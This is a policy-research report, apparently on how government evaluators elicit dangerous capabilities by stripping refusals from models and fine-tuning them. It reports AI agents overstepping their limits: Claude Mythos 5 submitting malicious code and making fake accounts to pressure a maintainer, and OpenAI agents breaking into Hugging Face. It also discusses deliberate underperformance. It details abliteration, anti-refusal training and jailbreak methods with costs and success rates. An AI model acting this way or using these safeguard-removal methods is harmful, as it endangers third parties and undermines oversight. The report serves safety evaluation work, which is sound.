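| NIST, joint UK–US assessment of Kimi K3, July 2026 | ExploitBench | Full control of the target in 0 of 41 tasks | Best models: 20 of 41 on average | None reported |
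| | The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 on average | Best US models: step 28.5 | |

CAISI also evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes scores for three of the earlier DeepSeek models and does not mention fine-tuning them. This omission is only weak evidence about how CAISI tested them, and it is unclear whether CAISI fine-tuned V4 Pro.

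Those DeepSeek scores show how much further training can matter. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and an update, R1-0528, four months later, built on the same pretrained model with more post-training. On the hacking test Cybench, CAISI measured 16.7% for R1 and 35.5% for the update. An evaluator who had tested only the January release would have recorded less than half the score that the same pretrained model soon reached. DeepSeek had far more money and skill than most attackers, so the comparison is better evidence of what a well-funded organisation could do than of what a small group could.

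AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code into working attacks, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking until then. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to attack from start to finish. It has no active defenders, and its designers deliberately included a route through it.

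Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so it is only a rough estimate of the model's reliability. The evaluators switched off the US closed models' system-level safeguards. They left Kimi K3's safeguards in place, but these did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Removing refusals would probably have changed its scores little, but training it to hack might have changed them a lot, and the assessment does not cover that possibility.

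Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June, so the joint report of 23 July was at least a partial exception. CAISI may have fine-tuned Kimi K3 or other models since then, in classified work or without publishing the results. Money may limit how much fine-tuning it does. Transformer puts CAISI's funds for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and a serious imitation of a well-funded attacker could cost millions for a single model.

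AISI's measurement of the gap between open and closed models is directly relevant to fine-tuning. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically competent beginner to those for specialists with ten years' experience. It then found the closed model with matching scores and compared release dates. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on these tasks and nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones, a simulated network. Earlier open-weight models, which AISI had tested internally in 2025, were six to ten months behind. AISI considers the result for The Last Ones weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than both GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that had not been at the frontier.

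AISI measured the gap using open-weight models as their developers released them and made no special effort at elicitation, so an attacker who fine-tunes one might close part of the gap. An attacker can also make more attempts with a cheaper model. A full run on The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which would help if V4-Pro occasionally succeeds but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

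If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays near its present size, a test of today's best closed model also roughly forecasts what open-weight models will be able to do in four to seven months. Access to closed models could then give governments time to prepare for open ones. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

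### Storing, deleting and containing altered models

An evaluator that makes a model more dangerous has to keep the result from getting out. The risk is greatest with open-weight models. If the evaluator trained a low-rank adapter, the dangerous part is a small file that works with a base model anyone can download. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and an adapter 0.4% of that size would take up less than one gigabyte. With a closed model, using an adapter reduces the risk because the adapter is useless without the base model. The developer can keep the base model and the evaluator can keep the adapter, so a thief would have to steal from both.

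Deleting the altered model may not eliminate it, because training leaves intermediate copies, backups and logs, any of which may be enough to rebuild it. If evaluators encrypt everything from the start, they can make every copy unreadable at once by destroying the keys. The training data and settings are dangerous too. If the fine-tuning cost $100, anyone who steals them can recreate the model for $100. Evaluators want to keep the data and settings so that others can check the result, and should guard them as carefully as the model.

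People's access also needs an end date. Hurel and colleagues treat access that persists after an evaluation as a separate risk, and recommend the standard security principles of giving each person only the permissions the work requires, for a limited time. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically and a record of who opened which files. They also warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, so the record should also cover what staff ask the model to do.

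An agent, a model that can use tools and act on its own, may cause harm during testing even if its weights stay secure. In July 2026, AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off and internet access on when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI analysed the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and reported that no harm resulted.

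When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The same model often identified the attack as harmful when asked about it separately. Evaluators therefore need a network that the agent cannot leave, and cannot rely on instructing it to stay within the test. Nobody had fine-tuned this model to be more dangerous, and a version trained for hacking would require at least as much caution.

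Containment can conflict with good elicitation. OpenAI gave its altered biology model a web browser because an attacker would have one, and removing such tools lowers the score. Evaluators can often avoid the conflict by giving the agent a stored copy of the web, imitation websites and passwords that work nowhere else. If a test needs the live internet, a filter outside the agent's control can let the agent read pages while blocking uploads, new accounts and messages. Before putting a model in the test environment, the evaluator should try to break out of it. Someone who can stop the run should watch it.

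After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, Congressman Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containment. He had also wanted a September vote on the act. Such rules would presumably apply to developers first, but government evaluators run the same kinds of test with the same safeguards removed.

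## Removing refusals and measuring what is left

The simplest thing an evaluator can learn from an altered model is what it can do once it stops refusing. Removing the refusals usually takes few resources. It is harder to confirm that they are gone, that removing them hasn't damaged the model, and that the remaining failures reflect a real lack of ability.

### Training that rewards compliance

The most familiar method is supervised training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Yang and colleagues needed 100 examples, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) used 51. So few are enough because the training mostly has to change how a reply begins. Once a model has started to answer, the most likely next words continue the answer. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a study of one common form of safety training, which found that a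 model kept its ability to write toxic text and learned to bypass it. Undoing such a bypass takes much less training than teaching a model a new ability.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, strengthened this method by training models on a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. Its *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that this removed the refusals of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and preserved the quality of its answers. The attack also worked on closed models that customers could fine-tune, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, despite the companies' moderation systems.

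Reinforcement learning can also remove refusals. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) had a model write several replies to the same harmful request. A second model scored each reply for how directly it met the request, how harmful it was and how much detail it gave. Training then made the above-average replies more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the original model helps protect its other abilities. Because each reply is judged only against the others, training can start from one that is only slightly less evasive than the rest. According to Microsoft (2026), where the researchers work, developers commonly use the same algorithm with a different reward to make models better behaved.

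Training on a single, fairly mild request was enough to make all 15 models tested, which had between 7 and 20 billion weights, refuse less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with 13% of the requests in a test called Sorry-Bench before the training and 93% after it, including requests in categories far removed from that of the training request. The researchers suggest that the training suppresses safety behaviour that all the categories share.

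### Abliteration and the single direction

Abliteration removes refusals without further training. As a model processes text, each layer passes on several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in space, and have found that some directions in that space correspond to recognisable concepts.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that corresponds to refusal. They recorded a model's activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. If *r* is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, then removing it from an activation *h* gives

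*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*) *r*.

The term in brackets measures how far *h* points along *r*, and the formula subtracts that much. In two dimensions, with *r* pointing along the first axis, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). A corresponding edit to the weights makes the change permanent.

Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful instructions. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The edit cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights, and it required examples of harmful requests but not of harmful answers. The researchers noted that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, and they did not claim that the result would hold for larger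 or later models.

Later work has confirmed that the edit works but complicated the explanation. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests that models decline, some because they are unsafe and others because they are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them to a model's activations increased refusals in nearly the same way, though removing them had less uniform effects. With the safety direction removed, models still declined roughly 30–50% of the vague or impossible requests, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets eliminated 70–87% of refusals in the three models tested.

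*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two more corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model can stop refusing while its activations still represent the request as harmful. Such a model might conceivably still give weaker answers to those requests, and counting refusals would not detect this.

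### Refusal rates before and after

The newest broad set of figures comes from Young, who applied several kinds of abliteration to ten models and had an automatic judge label their replies to 972 harmful requests. The table shows the results for the newer models.

| Model | Release | Refused before | After the most effective method | After the least effective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 89.9% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
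| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 89.3% | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 88.5% | 18.0% | 73.8% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | December 2025 | 84.1% | 10.8% | 68.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | June 2025 | 73.6% | 4.0% | 28.5% |

No method was best on every model, so trying just one is risky. An evaluator who tried only the least effective method on Gemma 4 would have concluded that the model's refusals were impossible to remove, but another method removed nearly all of them. Results also depend on chance. When Young repeated the automated search for the best edit on two small models with a different random starting point, the refusal rate typically changed by about 9 points, and in one case by 25.

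Refusal rates can fall below the lowest figures in the table. Young allowed each method only 100 trials and rejected edits that changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests by more than a set amount. Versions of Qwen3.8 and Olmo 3.1 that other people had already published refused 1.4% and 0.7% of the requests, and their average scores on ordinary tests were within a point of the originals'. In a pilot study in July 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point also reported that the abliterated models had almost no guardrails.

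Developers do not seem to be making refusals steadily harder to remove. If we compare the best result for each model with the best for its predecessor, Young's figures rose from 4% to 14% for Qwen and from 4% to 11% for Olmo, fell from 27% to under 1% for Gemma, and hardly changed for Mistral. Some academic defences do resist abliteration, at least until someone adapts the attack.

Russinovich and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with abliterated models that others had published. They multiplied the share of harmful requests that succeeded by the share of ordinary ability the model kept, so a method that broke the model would score badly. Across the 15 models, reinforcement learning averaged 81%, or 79% when they trained on one request, and abliteration averaged 69%. But on gpt-oss-20b, more harmful requests succeeded after abliteration than after reinforcement learning on three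 of the five safety tests. The models in both studies were much smaller than the strongest open-weight models, for which published before-and-after figures are scarce.

### A model that needs no alteration

An evaluator can sometimes get past a model's refusals without changing its weights. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model refused every plainly worded harmful request about weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and terrorism. The researchers also tried three jailbreaks through DeepSeek's official interface, and each succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every subject.

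One of the three was a prompt that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on all the requests, and the researchers estimated that it would take an attacker about 15 minutes. Another described a fictional user with special authorisation and took about 45 minutes. The third inserted a false safety assessment at the start of the model's own reply and took about two and a half hours. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

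If a jailbreak prompt already stops a model from refusing, fine-tuning to remove refusals would reveal little more. An evaluator could run the dangerous-capability tests with the jailbreak and reserve fine-tuning for teaching the model new skills. However, the jailbreak has to keep working throughout a test, and a task with many steps gives the model many more chances to refuse than a single question.

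A model's refusal rate depends heavily on the requests used to measure it. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused 100% of FAR.AI's harmful requests, but AISI found that it only occasionally refused hacking tasks, which were exercises in a test environment and presumably looked less harmful.

### What a low score means

If a refusal counts as a failure, then

observed score = (1 − refusal rate) × score when the model complies.

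A model that refuses 90% of the questions and answers 60% of the others correctly scores 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how dangerous a model is before and after someone removes its safeguards. They multiply the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests by its accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 mostly harmless multiple-choice questions. Most of the original Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while versions with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. For a model with 85% accuracy, raising compliance from 5% to 95% increases the product from about 4% to 81%.

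Evaluators can use the formula in reverse to estimate the true score without removing refusals, but only if the model would do as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. For example, if the observed score is 6% and the refusal rate is 90%, dividing 0.06 by 0.10 gives 60%. If its performance on the refused questions could differ, the evaluator knows only that the model answered 6% of all the questions correctly and 4% incorrectly. The true score could then be anywhere from 6%, if the model would get every refused question wrong, to 96%, if it would get them all right.

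The assumption fails when a model refuses mainly the hard questions. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, of which the model can answer 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which it can answer 30%. Its true score is 60%. If it refuses 40 of the hard questions, it gets 48 of the remaining 60 right, and the division gives 80%. If a model instead refuses questions on the topics it knows best, the estimate will be too low. Refusal training targets dangerous questions, which are often the specialised ones, so an evaluator shouldn't expect refusals to be random.

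Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. If the judge reports a refusal rate of 83% when the true rate is 90%, the estimate drops from 60% to 35%. An error of that size is realistic, since Young found that refusal rates based on counting stock refusal phrases differed from an automatic judge's by an average of 7 points per altered model. Even with the correct refusal rate, the 60% estimate would be based on only ten answers in a 100-question test, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 31% to 83%.

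The formula fails when a model deliberately gives weak answers. A model that answers every question but leaves out the essential step has a refusal rate of zero, so its low score looks like ignorance. Removing refusals may not change such answers.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's compliance with dangerous requests by its accuracy on mostly harmless questions. They acknowledge that the result will be too high if the model is less accurate on dangerous questions. They had little choice but to use different questions, because publishing dangerous ones with expert answers would be risky. A government with a secret set of dangerous questions can measure refusals and accuracy on the same ones.

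### Sorting "would not" from "could not"

Evaluators need a definition of refusal before they can label failures correctly. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) counts a reply as a refusal if it clearly declines or only offers generic safety advice. Any attempt at the task, even a partial one, counts as compliance. This rule is reasonable for measuring refusals, but it puts a useless half-answer in the same category as full instructions.

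In Young's four main pairs of models, a second automatic judge found only about 75% of the altered models' non-refusals to be harmful, and the rest were neither refusals nor clear compliance. The length limit also cut off two-thirds of the non-refusals. An evaluator who sees a failure should therefore check whether the model declined or deflected, gave an incoherent or truncated reply, or made a full attempt and got it wrong. Only a wrong full attempt is evidence that the model lacks the ability. In doubtful cases, the evaluator can pose an equally difficult harmless version of the task. If the model solves that version, its failure on the original probably reflects refusal rather than inability.

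Software can do most of the sorting cheaply. In *A Granular Study*, having one of OpenAI's models judge 2,000 replies cost about $5. But Young found that phrase-counting agreed less with the main automatic judge on altered models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement fell from 0.73 on the original models to 0.40 on the altered ones in the main comparison. Altered models often add a warning to an answer that otherwise complies, and a phrase count can mistake the warning for a refusal. Two judges based on language models agreed much better, at 0.82, but they could share the same errors, and Young had no human labels to check them against. People should read at least a sample of the replies, including some chosen at random and some on which the judges disagree.

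A test's format can hide refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) presents evidence from WMDP that models refuse less when they have to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. A model may therefore answer nearly every question on such a test and still refuse when someone asks for the same information in ordinary words, so evaluators need to measure the refusal rate in the same format as the score.

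The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can matter just as much. After Arditi and colleagues abliterated Llama 2 7B, it complied with 23% of harmful requests with its default system prompt and 80% without it. Anyone who runs the model privately can leave the prompt out, so the evaluator should too.

### Checking for damage

Removing refusals can make a model less capable overall, and the evaluator would then underestimate what a more careful attacker could get from it. If the altered model still refuses 10% of the questions and its accuracy on the rest has fallen from 60% to 50%, it scores 45%. The original model scored 6%, but a model that never refused and lost no accuracy would score 60%.

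Most published edits barely lower a model's scores on standard tests. Arditi and colleagues found hardly any change on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, consistently fell. Across the 42 altered models in Young's main comparison, the average change on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 1.

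Removing refusals can sometimes severely damage a model's abilities. When Young tried a corrected version of one method on Gemma 4 31B, it cut refusals by a further 20 points but also lowered the average ability score by 21 points and the score on one programming test by 53. Someone who looked only at refusals would have chosen the corrected version and then reported that the model was bad at programming. To limit side effects, the editing software compared the first token of replies to harmless requests, but this measure did not predict how much ability the models lost.

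Multiple-choice tests can miss damage to longer answers. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards with supervised training, WMDP accuracy stayed about the same, but a judge rated the models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10–30 points lower. The ratings fell less for larger models, and abliteration had almost no effect on them.

Abliteration can still change how a model makes decisions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) used a decision task that the original models never refused in 10,800 attempts, so any change had to be a side effect. Abliteration made a Gemma model express less confidence and a Qwen model express more. Such shifts could affect a test in which the model works alone and has to decide when to persist or give up.

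The most useful checks are harmless tasks close to the dangerous ones, such as ordinary virology questions or routine debugging, with the same format and length as the dangerous test. If the altered model does as well as the original on these tasks, a low score on the dangerous test is more likely to reflect a real limit. Young cites a model whose refusals had not been hiding much skill. Removing them raised its unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task rose only from 46% to 50%.

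### The developer's version or the evaluator's own

With a closed model, getting a helpful-only version from the developer requires almost nothing of the evaluator, and the version can be excellent. The developer has the original training data, so it can repeat the post-training without the refusal examples and avoid the damage that removing refusals later can cause. It can also remove refusals from the finished model much as an outsider would, which takes fewer resources but can cause the same damage. The evaluator should ask which method the developer used.

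Evaluators can make their own version of a small model cheaply, but hardware becomes a problem as models grow. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit can handle models of up to about 300 billion weights on a machine with eight high-end processors. However, FAR.AI's description, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, mentions training tests only up to 70 billion. For the largest Llama model, with 405 billion, the researchers had to write separate code to fine-tune a compressed copy, and they could not abliterate it. A government evaluator who wants to test the largest open-weight models needs more machines and engineers who can spread the work across them.

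If the evaluator removes a model's refusals itself, the result is easier to verify, because the evaluator knows which weights it started from and how it changed them, and can save the original for comparison. If the developer supplies the modified model, the evaluator can measure the remaining refusals on its own questions and compare the model's ordinary abilities with the public model's, but it cannot easily tell whether the developer started from an earlier or slightly weaker model. Equal scores on harmless tests in the same subjects would be reassuring, but they would not rule out the supplied model being weaker only on the dangerous material.

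Evaluators can also check the helpful-only version by comparing it with a jailbroken public model. If the jailbroken model gives better answers to dangerous questions, testing only the helpful-only version would understate the risk. The developer may have to switch off its filters for this comparison, which is a much smaller request than access to the weights.

For closed models, the developer's version is usually the better starting point, as long as the evaluator runs these checks. For open-weight models, the evaluator should make at least two versions by different methods, since a method that works on one model can fail on another. If the versions' scores differ widely, at least one removal was incomplete or damaged the model. The higher score, once confirmed on fresh questions, is then the better estimate of what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

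## Training the model for the dangerous task

A model that no longer refuses still has only the skills its developer gave it, but an attacker with enough money can teach it more. The most detailed published test of this, which Wallace and colleagues described in August 2025, is OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could manage without it.

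### The attacker and the training

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good systems for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data on harmful tasks, and a computing budget of perhaps $1 million to $10 million. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. OpenAI simulated the attacker using the software it uses to train its own reasoning models, which is probably better than what most such attackers would have. The paper does not give the cost of OpenAI's runs, so it is hard to say what a smaller budget would have achieved.

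The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They tested this "anti-refusal" version separately to show how much of any later gain came from compliance alone.

For biology, OpenAI continued training gpt-oss with reinforcement learning while the model used a web browser. The training material included public and in-house biology questions, browsing tasks, and laboratory procedures in which gpt-oss had to find errors inserted by another OpenAI model, o3. In early experiments, gpt-oss had fallen furthest behind human experts at finding such errors.

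For hacking, the model was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, university and unclassified levels. It could use a browser and a command line with common security tools.

OpenAI did not train a version of gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third category in its framework. The researchers thought that the model was far from High capability in that category and that a little more training was unlikely to change this.

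### Large gains in biology

Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. The table shows the four main tests, with expert results from the paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*. On multiple-choice questions, the "consensus" result is the score from using the experts' most common answer to each question.

| Test | Task | Expert results | gpt-oss after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
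| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Median 42%, upper baseline 54% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 80th percentile 36.4% | Below |

The released model scored about zero on Gryphon Free Response because it always refused, so most of that jump came from ability that the refusals had hidden. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Training on specialist material contributed less and left the model below expert level at finding errors in procedures. A small group with a few thousand dollars might therefore get much of the gain that OpenAI measured for an attacker with a million.

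The main closed model used for comparison was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. In the model card, which reports results for the release version of gpt-oss rather than the slightly earlier one in the paper, o3 is ahead on Tacit Knowledge too. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the trained model did about as well as o3 on average.

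OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The trained gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but usually by a small margin. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, but the original gpt-oss was also significantly ahead of the other three there, so the extra training does not explain that lead. On SecureBio's tests, the trained gpt-oss scored about 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

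OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained model had not reached High in biology or hacking, and OpenAI released gpt-oss. In the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

The researchers ran two smaller experiments to look for gains that the training might have missed. In the first, the model answered each multiple-choice question several times and the researchers took the most common answer, which did not raise the score. This method can correct occasional errors, but if a model usually picks the wrong answer to a question, sampling more answers makes that wrong answer more likely to be the most common one.

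For gpt-oss's pretraining, OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. The second experiment tested whether the halving mattered. The researchers removed refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way, and it did about as well as gpt-oss in biology. An attacker might therefore gain little by restoring the missing biology data. However, the two models differ in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that training on the filtered documents could still raise scores.

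### Little gain in hacking

The trained model scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI, the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to plan an attack and carry out a chain of steps. No model, including o3, solved any of them unaided. The paper implies that models had some success when the researchers gave them a rough plan, but the model card reports that they still solved none of the ranges. OpenAI ran 30 trials per evaluation, and 30 failures on one range would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. The result therefore shows that success is uncommon but doesn't rule it out.

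The changes that helped most in biology made little difference in hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, waiting for slow commands, making mistakes with tools or abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for this kind of work, so training it on another 264 challenges helped little.

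The researchers also tried supervised training on successful solutions by a stronger internal model, a precursor to o3. They had gpt-oss reword the solutions, because imitation often works better when the examples resemble the model's own writing. In another experiment, the model proposed several next steps and chose the best one. No method added more than four percentage points.

### What pass@k measures

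OpenAI reported its hacking results as pass@12, the probability of solving a challenge at least once in 12 attempts. It ran each challenge 16 times. If a model succeeds in one of 16 runs, a random selection of 12 will include the success 75% of the time. The model therefore scores 75% on that challenge under pass@12, compared with about 6% under pass@1, so pass@12 already accounts for an attacker who keeps trying.

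For a single task and independent attempts, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. For many tasks, evaluators average this value across tasks. As *k* grows, the average never exceeds what the formula gives for a single task with the average success probability. It is usually much lower, because extra attempts don't help on tasks the model already solves or on those it cannot solve at all.

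The invented figures below compare two sets of 100 tasks. In the uniform set, the model has a 20% chance of solving each task. In the mixed set, it has a 90% chance on 20 tasks, a 5% chance on 40 and no chance on the other 40, so its average success rate on the first attempt is also 20%.

| Attempts per task | Uniform set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 12 | 93% | 38% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 60% |

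To allow for this slower rise, Wallace and colleagues replaced *k* in the formula with *k* raised to a power α:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α).

If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts help only as much as 10 independent ones. The researchers fitted *p* and α to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

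The estimate is rough, and the evidence supports little more precision than "probably hundreds" of attempts. The fitted curve approaches 100%, which would be right only if no challenge were beyond the model. If some are, as in the mixed set, the true curve could level off before 75%. The estimate of 367 is also far above the 16 runs that OpenAI normally made per challenge. A caption in the paper gives a different target, a human professional level of 50%, as the one that would take hundreds of attempts to reach. The researchers describe α as a measure of how much attempts resemble each other, but a mixture of easy and hard challenges bends the curve in the same way.

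Wallace and colleagues think that hundreds of attempts might be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### What the study may have missed

The training sets were small, and the researchers acknowledge that their data left out many skills. The hacking set covered cryptography well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A richer attacker could pay specialists to write more tasks.

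The tools were also basic. Earlier studies had found that models do better at hacking when a program helps them keep track of their progress and hand parts of the task to other copies of themselves. OpenAI suggests that specialist software or combining several models might also have helped.

Better tools might fix several of the hacking failures. Guidelines by METR (2024) separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. Evaluators may repair a spurious failure during the final test, or count the run as a success. They should try to overcome real failures on practice tasks but must accept any that remain in the final test. A mistake in passing a command to a tool looks spurious, because an attacker's programmer could probably correct it in an afternoon. Giving up on a promising approach looks more like a real failure. OpenAI does not say how many failures were of each kind, so the benefit of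 better tools is hard to judge.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the open-weight rivals as it did gpt-oss, and in its main biology comparison it did not let them browse. It partly made up for this by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that apparently combines DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The difference in treatment probably made gpt-oss look stronger relative to its rivals than it was. This strengthens OpenAI's claim that the release added little to what attackers could already get, since a rival that matched gpt-oss without fine-tuning might have surpassed it with fine-tuning. But the study shows much less about how dangerous those rivals could become.

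Small differences between models may also be due to chance. OpenAI scored models on 52 TroubleshootingBench questions, so a score near 36% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and a model a few points below the expert level is not clearly below it. The expert level is uncertain too, because the 80th percentile of 12 people depends on only a few of them. For hacking, OpenAI calculated margins of error by resampling the attempts at each challenge, which accounts for chance variation between attempts but not for the choice of challenges. The captions call these margins 95% intervals, but the method described in a footnote gives 90% intervals, which are narrower.

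### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. It gave them an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session. The preliminary results came from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, and OpenAI considered the reviewers' advice when it then ran the gpt-oss experiments.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. The table gives its own count of what OpenAI adopted.

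| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Further tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR also writes that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as implemented in its model card. The card's summary gives only combined figures for all reviewers. It says OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. The difference between METR's count of eight and OpenAI's nine may come from METR's request for clear criteria for the High level, which METR considers only partially addressed and OpenAI lists as implemented.

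OpenAI changed the experiment in response to some of the advice. METR asked for training data more like ProtocolQA, so OpenAI added the procedures with inserted errors. OpenAI also reported results for the anti-refusal version, which helped distinguish refusals from lack of ability. It also added TroubleshootingBench, for which experts based the questions on procedures that cannot be found online.

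METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests in use at the time. If the trained gpt-oss had passed ProtocolQA as well, OpenAI might have had to classify the model as High. Reviewers recommended dropping the test because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests did not.

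When METR published its review, OpenAI had not disclosed its threshold for High in biology. It had published an indicative level for TroubleshootingBench, the 36.4% in the table of biology results, but no rule for combining the tests. A model might have to beat the experts on every test, on most of them or only on certain ones. The trained gpt-oss beat the experts on one test, scored between two expert levels on another and scored below the experts on two, so outsiders cannot tell how close it came to the threshold.

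METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. Its nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve the review before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and final papers. A government that commissions an outside review could avoid giving the developer approval over the whole review by agreeing beforehand which details are secret and leaving the reviewer free to publish the rest.

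### Applying AISI's elicitation protocol

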